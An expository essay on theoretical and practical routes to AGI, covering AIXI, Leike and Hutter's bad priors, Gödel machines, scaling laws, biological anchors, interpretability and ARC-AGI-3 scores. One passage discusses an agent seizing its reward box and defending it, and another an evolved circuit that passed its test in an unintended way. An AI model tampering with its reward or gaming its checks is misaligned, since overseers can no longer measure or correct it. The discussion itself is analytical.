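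In each cycle the agent acts, and the world returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over its life. It does not know how the world works, but Hutter assumes that some computer program could produce the world's responses. AIXI considers every possible program, discards those that contradict its experience and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

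Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule in one line. It is easier to read in two:

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The symbols have these meanings:

- *k* is the present cycle and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, observation and reward in a given cycle.
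- *q* is a program that might be running the world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.
- *U* is a universal computer. It runs *q* on the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that would follow.
- *W* is the total weight of the programs that reproduce both the agent's past and one imagined future. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.
- Σ[oₖrₖ] adds up the results over everything the agent might perceive next, and max[aₘ] assumes that it will also choose the best action later. "Arg max" picks out the action that gives the largest total.

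The way AIXI alternates between choosing and adding resembles Shannon's backward calculation for chess, but AIXI averages over possible worlds instead of assuming that an opponent will make the best reply.

Suppose a box has two buttons and only three programs could be running it. A 2-bit program gives no points for either button. A 3-bit program gives 4 points for the left button and none for the right. A 4-bit program gives 4 points for the left and 10 for the right. AIXI assigns them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. It has pressed the left button once and received 4 points, which rules out the 2-bit program. The 3-bit program has twice the weight of the 4-bit one, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3.

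If only one press remains, the left button is worth 4 points and the right is worth 3.3 on average, so AIXI presses left. If three presses remain, pressing left every time earns 12. If AIXI presses right first, it has a 2/3 chance of earning nothing and then switching to left for a total of 8, and a 1/3 chance of earning 10 and then continuing to press right for a total of 30. The average is 15.3, so AIXI tries the right button. The formula contains no separate instruction to explore, but AIXI explores here because enough presses remain for it to use what it learns.

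The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way.

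### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same weights. They define the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every computable environment μ

Here *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small *K* because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

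Suppose the three button programs are the only environments, a game lasts three presses, and 30 points count as a reward of 1. An agent that always presses left scores 1/8 × 12/30 + 1/16 × 12/30, or 0.075. An agent that always presses right scores 0.063. The best strategy is to try right once and switch to left if that gives no points, which scores 1/8 × 8/30 + 1/16 × 1, or 0.096. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this same weighted sum.

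The measure rewards good judgement on average, though good judgement sometimes leads to a bad result. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks you "Yes or no?" about each. Whenever you say yes, you keep the note. By the thirteenth note you say yes without hesitation, but this time he shoots you. A less intelligent person who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and survived, but nobody would call that the more intelligent answer.

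### Why nobody can run AIXI

AIXI has to find every program that fits its experience, but some programs run forever without producing the next output. No general method can identify all of these programs in advance, so no computer can carry out the calculation. Hutter shows that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, but nobody could tell when they had settled.

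He therefore designed a bounded version called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. Search through every possible proof up to a chosen length for proofs that some program never overestimates the reward it will earn.
2. Keep the programs with such a proof, and discard any longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps. Each one proposes an action and an estimate of the future reward.
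4. Take the action with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a useless program could be chosen in every cycle by giving an enormous estimate of its reward. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXI*tl*, which requires the proofs, does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. But a program may act well even if nobody can prove that its estimates aren't too high.

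Each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* time. A program of 1,000 bits is as long as 125 letters of text, about one sentence, and there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length. Running each for a microsecond to choose a single action would take more than 10²⁸⁷ years. Doubling the computer's speed would allow programs only one bit longer. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, since a proof about a program is usually longer than the program itself. Shannon's method was impractical too, but chess programmers could cut the search short and their programs still played well. Doing the same for AIXI would require knowing which few of the 10³⁰¹ candidates are worth running, and working that out is most of the problem of building an AGI.

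Researchers have approximated AIXI on a small scale. The most successful version that Hutter described in 2012 used a restricted family of world models and sampled possible futures. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games, and thought a variant of this one might do it. In 2015 DeepMind reported a single method that learned 49 Atari games, but it trained a neural network rather than approximating AIXI.

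### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's weights depend on the universal computer *U*. The choice of *U* makes little difference to pure prediction. Changing it alters the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, and a predictor that starts with bad weights makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because each mistake corrects the weights. But an agent gets no such correction for actions it never tries.

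Leike and Hutter (2015) show how serious this is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which constructs universal computers that make AIXI behave almost arbitrarily badly. We can illustrate their main idea by adding a fourth program to the two-button box. In this program, the left button gives 4 points, but the right button gives nothing, and pressing it once stops the left button from ever giving points again. If the language makes this program short enough to have a quarter of the probability when three presses remain, pressing right first is worth three quarters of 15.3 points, or about 11.5, which is less than the 12 points from pressing left every time.

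AIXI therefore never presses the right button, even if doing so would actually give it 10 points. Its experience cannot correct this, because all the remaining programs predict the same 4 points for each press of the left button.

Leike and Hutter prove this for any strategy that a computer can follow. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, they can choose *U* so that AIXI assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to getting zero reward for ever if it departs from the strategy. AIXI will then follow the strategy as long as its expected reward for doing so is above 0.01. If the task is to predict ones and zeros, it might get only a third of them right, whereas tossing a coin would get half. A different choice of *U* can give almost the maximum intelligence score to an agent that does nothing.

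Leike and Hutter agree that such a computer is an unnatural choice, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a short translator between the chosen computer and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. In the 99 per cent example, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic computer, so a short translator in that direction does not guarantee sensible behaviour.

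They also weaken an earlier argument for AIXI. Hutter had proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every agent, because for any strategy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. Knowledge of the actual world is more useful than this kind of optimality. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since a system that starts with knowledge of roads would do better on Earth.

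Forcing AIXI to explore more would overcome the dogma, but the known method sometimes makes the agent take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The agent can also meet the method's standard of success by entering a trap, since every action is equally good once it can no longer escape. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard for a generally intelligent agent would be. Chess does not have this problem, because its rules completely determine the best move.

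### Agents inside the world they model

In Hutter's model, the agent and its environment are two separate computers that exchange messages, and neither can access the other's working memory. A real machine runs on chips that are part of its environment. Somebody can unplug or reprogram it, and its own actions can damage it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant address this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), whose title is the usual name for the study of agents that are part of the world they model.

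AIXI cannot represent its own situation correctly. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, but no computer can simulate AIXI, so none of those worlds contains AIXI. The bounded version has a similar problem, because it needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps to choose an action, and a program limited to *t* steps has no time to simulate the agent.

A more practical difficulty is that an agent must survive to keep learning. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. It cannot learn from this mistake, so it needs some built-in knowledge of how to stay alive, as animals have. The formula does not specify that knowledge, so an engineer would have to decide what to build in.

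The reward is also part of the world. Nate Soares discussed this in a 2015 essay, *MIRI's Approach*, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. He imagined a box that asks questions and scores the answers. If the box is indestructible, a bounded version of AIXI will become very good at answering. If it is not, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open the box and make it give top marks for ever.

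Hutter considered this possibility in 2003 and thought AIXI would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. His answer assumes that tampering harms the agent. If AIXI could fix its reward at the maximum and then protect the box, the formula would give it no reason not to do so.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares used unlimited computing power to test how well people understand a problem. He asked the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, with the goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. The goal was deliberately simple, since diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program the computer to pursue it.

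A program for this job would need to model the world, predict the results of its possible actions and rank those results by the amount of diamond. AIXI's candidate programs predict what the agent will observe, but they don't help with the ranking because they do not label anything inside them as a carbon atom. Even if a programmer found the atoms in one model, the agent might later replace that model with a better one that describes protons, neutrons and electrons, and would then have to identify diamond again in the new model. Soares said that nobody could yet write a program that keeps the same goal through such a change, even with unlimited computing power.

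Soares concluded that people "couldn't yet create an artificial general intelligence by brute force". This is too strong if AGI means a machine that can do the work people do. He says that unlimited computing power would solve any problem in which an indestructible box scores the results, including answering questions about a conversation. If somebody could score intellectual work reliably, such a machine might do most of it. AGI therefore has something like Shannon's first step, subject to the problems with *U*. In 2015 there was still no way to make the machine pursue a chosen goal in the world instead of a high score.

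Soares also argued that someone who cannot write a program for the Jupiter-sized computer probably isn't ready to design a practical program. Good precedents support doing the theory first. Turing and Church worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. Legg's thesis describes how to solve reinforcement learning problems in principle, and DeepMind's founders cited it as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on AGI.

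Soares's test is reasonable for someone who wants a design specification, but failing it does not rule out a training recipe. He acknowledged that researchers had already made neural networks much more capable by trial and error.

He thought that trial and error without a theory was possible but dangerous. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple imitation of evolution to search for a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One solution did not use the usual capacitors. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed the test but would have failed in a room without that computer. A simulation without radio waves would not have revealed the problem.

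### Gödel machines

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter's colleague at a Swiss institute, proposed the Gödel machine, which would avoid such surprises by changing its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected reward. It starts with one program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs, and it can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

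Proving that a change will help is very hard, because the machine needs an exact mathematical description of its hardware, its environment and the effect of the new code. Programmers make most improvements without such proofs, and the machine would have to reject those improvements however well they worked. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version of the idea was not possible until powerful agents based on language models appeared.

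*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that replaces the proof with a test of each change. It begins with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the program code that gives it tools and organises its work. In each round, the system chooses parents from an archive of earlier agents. Each parent proposes a change to its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that work stay in the archive even if they score lower than their parents, because a change that seems poor at first may lead to a good one later.

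The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better tools for editing files and ways to compare several attempted solutions. The gains are substantial, but they are in programming, and passing a test does not guarantee that a change will help on other tasks, as with Bird and Layzell's radio.

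The system also could not change its language model or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Later projects have loosened or refined the rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

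Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have changed its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the only evidence of improvement is the new version's test score. A language model proposes the changes, and its inner workings were learned in training rather than written by programmers.

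## Building a system by training, without a blueprint

The dispute over whether people must understand intelligence before they can build it is largely about whether building AGI is more like breeding horses or building a nuclear reactor. People bred faster horses for centuries before anyone knew what a gene was, but nobody built a reactor until physicists understood fission. Training is closer to breeding, because developers select for results and do not write the mechanism that produces them.

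### Deutsch's case for theory first

David Deutsch thinks that AGI is physically possible but that nobody will build it without a better theory of knowledge. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he calls the problem "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that people guess at explanations, criticise their guesses and keep the ones that survive, rather than deriving theories from experience. Deutsch thinks that programmers who ignore this cannot begin to say what an AGI program has to do. He compares building a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas with treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

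Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from 2019, turned this into an objection to training itself:

1. Training needs a test, fixed in advance, that scores what the program does.
2. A thinking person's goals are ideas too, and the person invents and revises them along the way.
3. No fixed test can therefore define success for an AGI.
4. So anyone who wants an AGI will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective.

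Deutsch illustrates this with chess. Every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has focused the search more narrowly on moves that are likely to win. An AGI could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game.

The fourth step does not follow from the third, because a process with a fixed test can produce a creature whose goals differ from what the test selects for. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception and study prime numbers. Deutsch himself calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting, and no theory of knowledge guided it. He briefly considers evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a simulated world. He objects mainly that success would involve creating vast suffering. He also fears that it would produce a society that suppresses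 new ideas, as he believes human societies did for hundreds of thousands of years. These are good reasons not to try, but they do not show that a theory has to come first.

Deutsch also requires an AGI to be able to disobey, so a machine that did the whole range of intellectual work on request would not qualify.

He estimates that surprisingly little is missing. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so he infers that the information for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thinks "just a single idea" might be enough, though it would have to be one of the best ever. The DNA differences would fit in roughly a hundred megabytes, and most are probably unrelated to thinking. But they modify an ape brain that can already see, remember and plan a route to food. An engineer has no such brain to start from, so a small genetic difference does not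 show that the whole program is short.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed avoiding most of the programming by writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might write that much in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

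Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to heredity, changes to that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

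Turing also noticed a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So Turing wanted a second way to communicate, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders.

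Developers of language models face the same limit. After a model predicts the next word or piece of a word, it receives the correct answer from among perhaps 128,000 candidates, which provides up to 17 bits of information. A pass or fail at the end of an hour-long task provides at most one bit. This is one reason developers train models on text first and use rewards later.

Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In 1950 he had little evidence that this approach would work. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

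### The bitter lesson and prosaic AI

Later evidence came from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In a 1970s speech recognition competition funded by DARPA, the US military research agency, statistical models that needed much more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinders, but neural networks that learn from examples now do much better. Go programs improved greatly once they searched on a large scale and learned by playing against themselves.

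In each case Sutton describes, built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but then progress levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes it. He advises researchers to build in only methods of discovery, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex.

Sutton's examples refute the claim that people must always understand a skill before a machine can have it. But like the stories of flight and fission, they are cases that one author selected, so they don't show how often the pattern holds. In all of them it is also easy to check success, such as whether a program won a game or transcribed a sentence correctly, and this matters to Deutsch. The winning methods also contained insights. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks use convolution, which means looking for the same pattern everywhere in an image. His lesson could hold even if another such insight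 is still missing. In a 2025 interview he doubted that language models follow his advice, because they imitate what people have written and do not learn from the results of their own actions.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour but be built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10 per cent. His evidence, similar to Sutton's, was that learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that required understanding how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, the first ten of which have now passed.

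A common objection to this prospect is that trained programs are narrow. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a 2021 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, responds by distinguishing a learning algorithm from the program it produces. DeepMind's AlphaZero began as a learning algorithm and became a Go player after playing a huge number of games against itself. That Go player could not play chess, but the same learning algorithm mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi when trained on them. The algorithm could not have learned to invent rockets, because that is not a game it can play against itself.

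This is a partial reply to Floridi's tree-climber analogy. The method by which a system learned to park a car is a good deal more useful for building general intelligence than the parking skill itself, which may be no use at all. Alexander also argues that human brains look like much larger rat brains, so making a general learner bigger may be most of what is needed. That is more speculative, since nobody knows how much of the difference between people and rats comes from size. He thought human motivation and attention were the features most likely to require a breakthrough.

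### What engineers specify

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they make them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) observes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 release neither weights nor architecture, and that most companies that do release weights leave their training data partly or wholly undocumented. One of the most detailed accounts of a model near the frontier is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek estimated that the larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. Its engineers made these choices, among others:

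| Choice | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|
| Layers | 61 |
| Numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) between layers | 7,168 |
| Sub-networks, called experts, in each layer | 384, of which each token uses 6, plus one that every token uses |
| Weights | 1.6 trillion, of which each token uses 49 billion |
| Training text | 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, long documents and other material |
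| Main objective | Predict the next token |
| Text per adjustment of the weights | Up to 94.4 million tokens |
| Multiplier for each adjustment | 0.0002 for most of the training, then falling to 0.00002 |

The term "expert" is misleading, because no engineer assigned one expert to chemistry and another to French. In the first three layers, a fixed formula picks the experts based on which token is being processed. In the other layers, the network learns which experts to use. Whatever information each expert holds comes from training.

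After this stage, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent. It trained each specialist first on good examples and then with reinforcement learning. Rules or software tests scored answers that were easy to check. For tasks such as writing, the engineers wrote marking guides and had the model grade attempts, while training it to grade better. Finally, they trained a single model to match the outputs of more than ten specialists.

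In training, the network learned methods that this recipe does not contain, such as how to divide two numbers or find a bug in a program. DeepSeek published all 1.6 trillion weights, but reading them does not show what those methods are.

The engineers do not fully understand parts of the training recipe itself. During training, the error sometimes jumped, so they chose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights and capped certain values inside the network at 10. Both remedies worked, but *DeepSeek-V4* says that a comprehensive theoretical understanding of why "remains an open question".

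*K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a training recipe that outsiders can follow in full. The team released six models with their training data, code and 380 snapshots taken during training. The work involved a lot of trial and error. When the team applied its reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to the smallest model, the outputs lost their variety, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. Two slightly larger models tended to get stuck in repetitive loops, and the team added a stage of training to correct this. The specialist coding models turned out better when they started from a model already trained on mathematics. This is close to the process Turing described, in which an experimenter changes the child machine and sees whether it learns better.

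### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one result of training fairly well, which is the average error in predicting text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *P*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The formula predicts the average loss per token. No model can remove the 1.69, since even a perfect model of language could not predict exactly what somebody will write. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Later researchers questioned the exact constants, but the formula's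 general form has held up.

Hoffmann's team trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, a loss of about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14.4 per cent for the correct token. Multiplying both the weights and the text by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation, lowers the loss to 1.81 and raises the typical probability to 16.3 per cent. With unlimited weights and text, the probability would reach 18.5 per cent.

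Regularities like this let engineers use cheap training runs to plan expensive ones. *K2-Horizon* reports that four models, the largest nearly ten times the size of the smallest, had almost identical loss curves once the team put the curves on a common scale. But it is hard to say what a rise from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent will enable a model to do.

One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a long multiplication, and the probability a model gives these answers rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The model has learned to multiply, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00005, a change nobody could detect in the overall curve, let alone predict.

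Steady improvement can also look like a sudden new ability because many useful tasks require several correct steps. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each right 80 per cent of the time, it completes 11 per cent of jobs. At 90 per cent per step it completes 35 per cent, and at 98 per cent it completes 82 per cent.

The gains from making a model larger can be uneven, as DeepSeek's two models show. The larger has more than five times as many weights as the smaller, and DeepSeek trained them on almost the same amount of text. Before any specialist training, the larger model scored 55.2 per cent on a test of short factual questions, and the smaller scored 30.1. On a broad multiple-choice examination, the larger scored 90.1 and the smaller 88.7. The larger model did slightly worse on a set of Chinese mathematics problems, scoring 90.9 against 93.6.

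Developers can sometimes also forecast scores on particular tests. The K2-Horizon team chose its mixture of training text by predicting how full-sized models would score on benchmarks. This method can't predict abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### How much computation a search for intelligence might take

If training can find an intelligent program without anybody understanding how it works, we still need to estimate how much computation the search would take. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to do this in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". She used reference points from biology to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI, one with an economic impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

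Her lowest anchor was a human lifetime. She assumed the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches adulthood in roughly 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor was evolution. All the nervous systems alive at a typical moment might together have done 10²⁵ operations a second, which comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations over about a billion years. That is towards the low end of the range implied by Shulman and Bostrom's figures for rerunning the evolution of nervous systems.

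Cotra put most of her confidence in estimates in between. For these, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need. She then forecast the price of computation, spending and improvements in algorithms. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

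A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight the token uses. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or twice the lifetime anchor. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it gives about 10²⁵. The largest published estimate for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 500 times the lifetime anchor, but the evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger than that. If a training run of that size costs around $500 million, a search on evolution's scale would cost about a billion times the world's annual output at the same price per operation.

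Developers have therefore used far more computation than the lifetime anchor without producing a machine that everyone accepts as an AGI. This counts against the idea that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough with present methods. Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5 per cent because evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, while a neural network starts with random parameters. The lifetime figure leaves out evolution's contribution.

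The evolution anchor may be much too high, since engineers could select directly for intelligence, or too low, because of the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

In 2021 Yudkowsky objected to the whole method, arguing that the computation a brain uses has no known relation to the computation an engineered search needs. Similarly, knowing how much a bird eats is little help in estimating how much fuel an airliner burns. A better algorithm could make any of the anchors irrelevant. Earlier forecasters had also compared computers with brains, and some had expected human-level machines by about 2010.

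The rate at which algorithms improve is a large source of error. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study of language models that it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 30,000.

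Deutsch's objection is more basic. If training cannot produce creative thought, no amount of computation will change that. The anchors are based on the assumption that he is wrong. They help show what follows from that assumption, but a range of 17 powers of ten is wide enough for forecasters to reach very different dates.

### Looking inside a trained model

People can still study a system after training it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method called circuit tracing. Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of "features" that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others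 and the final answer. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check whether its answer changed as expected.

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model worked through an intermediate step rather than just recalling a memorised answer.

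They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. No engineer wrote this method. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand the results. The substitute also only approximates the original model. In a small test model, the best version had the same most likely next word as the original about half the time. The method also does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to use, which can be the most important part of a calculation.

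In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied one small skill in much more detail. When a text has lines of fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line will break, although it receives tokens rather than individual letters. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Parts of the network then rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, which shows how much room is left. This explains a learned algorithm, but it took a long paper to explain just how a model predicts line breaks.

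Such results partly explain how trained systems work, but they fall far short of what rocket engineers knew about the Saturn, because nobody can use them to calculate what a model will do in a new situation. That gap may not close quickly. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably continue to teach people little about how those systems work. It adds that a real science of AI would probably help people make systems more powerful well before it helped make them safe.

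### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would also avoid the need for a theory of intelligence. Researchers would cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron and connection. They would then simulate the neurons on a computer, connected as they were in the brain. If the copy were accurate enough, it would think, even if nobody could explain why.

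Copying a brain still requires some understanding of its parts. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but forty years later no simulation reproduces the full range of the worm's behaviour. A wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience, and it leaves out chemicals that spread between neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore divides the work into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and building models that combine the two.

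Mapping has advanced furthest. In 2024 a large collaboration published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. So a crude copy can reproduce part of what a brain does. But the simulation had no body and could not learn, and feeding reflexes are a small part of what a fly can do.

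In 2025 another collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, along with recordings of many of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Later that year, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about nine million neurons on the scale of a whole mouse cortex. Nobody had a complete map to copy, so they generated the connections from statistics about mouse brains, and the simulation does not emulate any actual mouse. For brains of that size, the main limit is now a lack of measurements rather than computing power.

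## How close present systems are and what they may lack

Trained models now solve research problems in mathematics, which no brain emulation can do. It is harder to say how near they are to AGI, because the answer depends heavily on the test. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat most people at unfamiliar puzzle games but failed about nine in ten long professional tasks.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games without instructions. A player sees a small grid and a few controls, and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People had solved every game when the benchmark came out in March 2026. No leading model had reached 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In September Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software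 around it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

A score on this benchmark measures how few actions a model needs compared with a person, not the share of games it solves. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions the person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. At launch, the person used for comparison was the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

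Astra's two scores differ because the two test setups retained different information from earlier in the game. ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves, keeps any notes Astra writes but discards the private reasoning behind them. The provider's adapter preserves that reasoning and, when the record of play grows too long, replaces the record with a summary.

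OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. For Astra, memory mattered more than extra thinking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

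François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses built to beat the benchmark (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). By that standard, 99.9 per cent fairly measures how well Astra plays such games when set up as people actually use it, and 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer.

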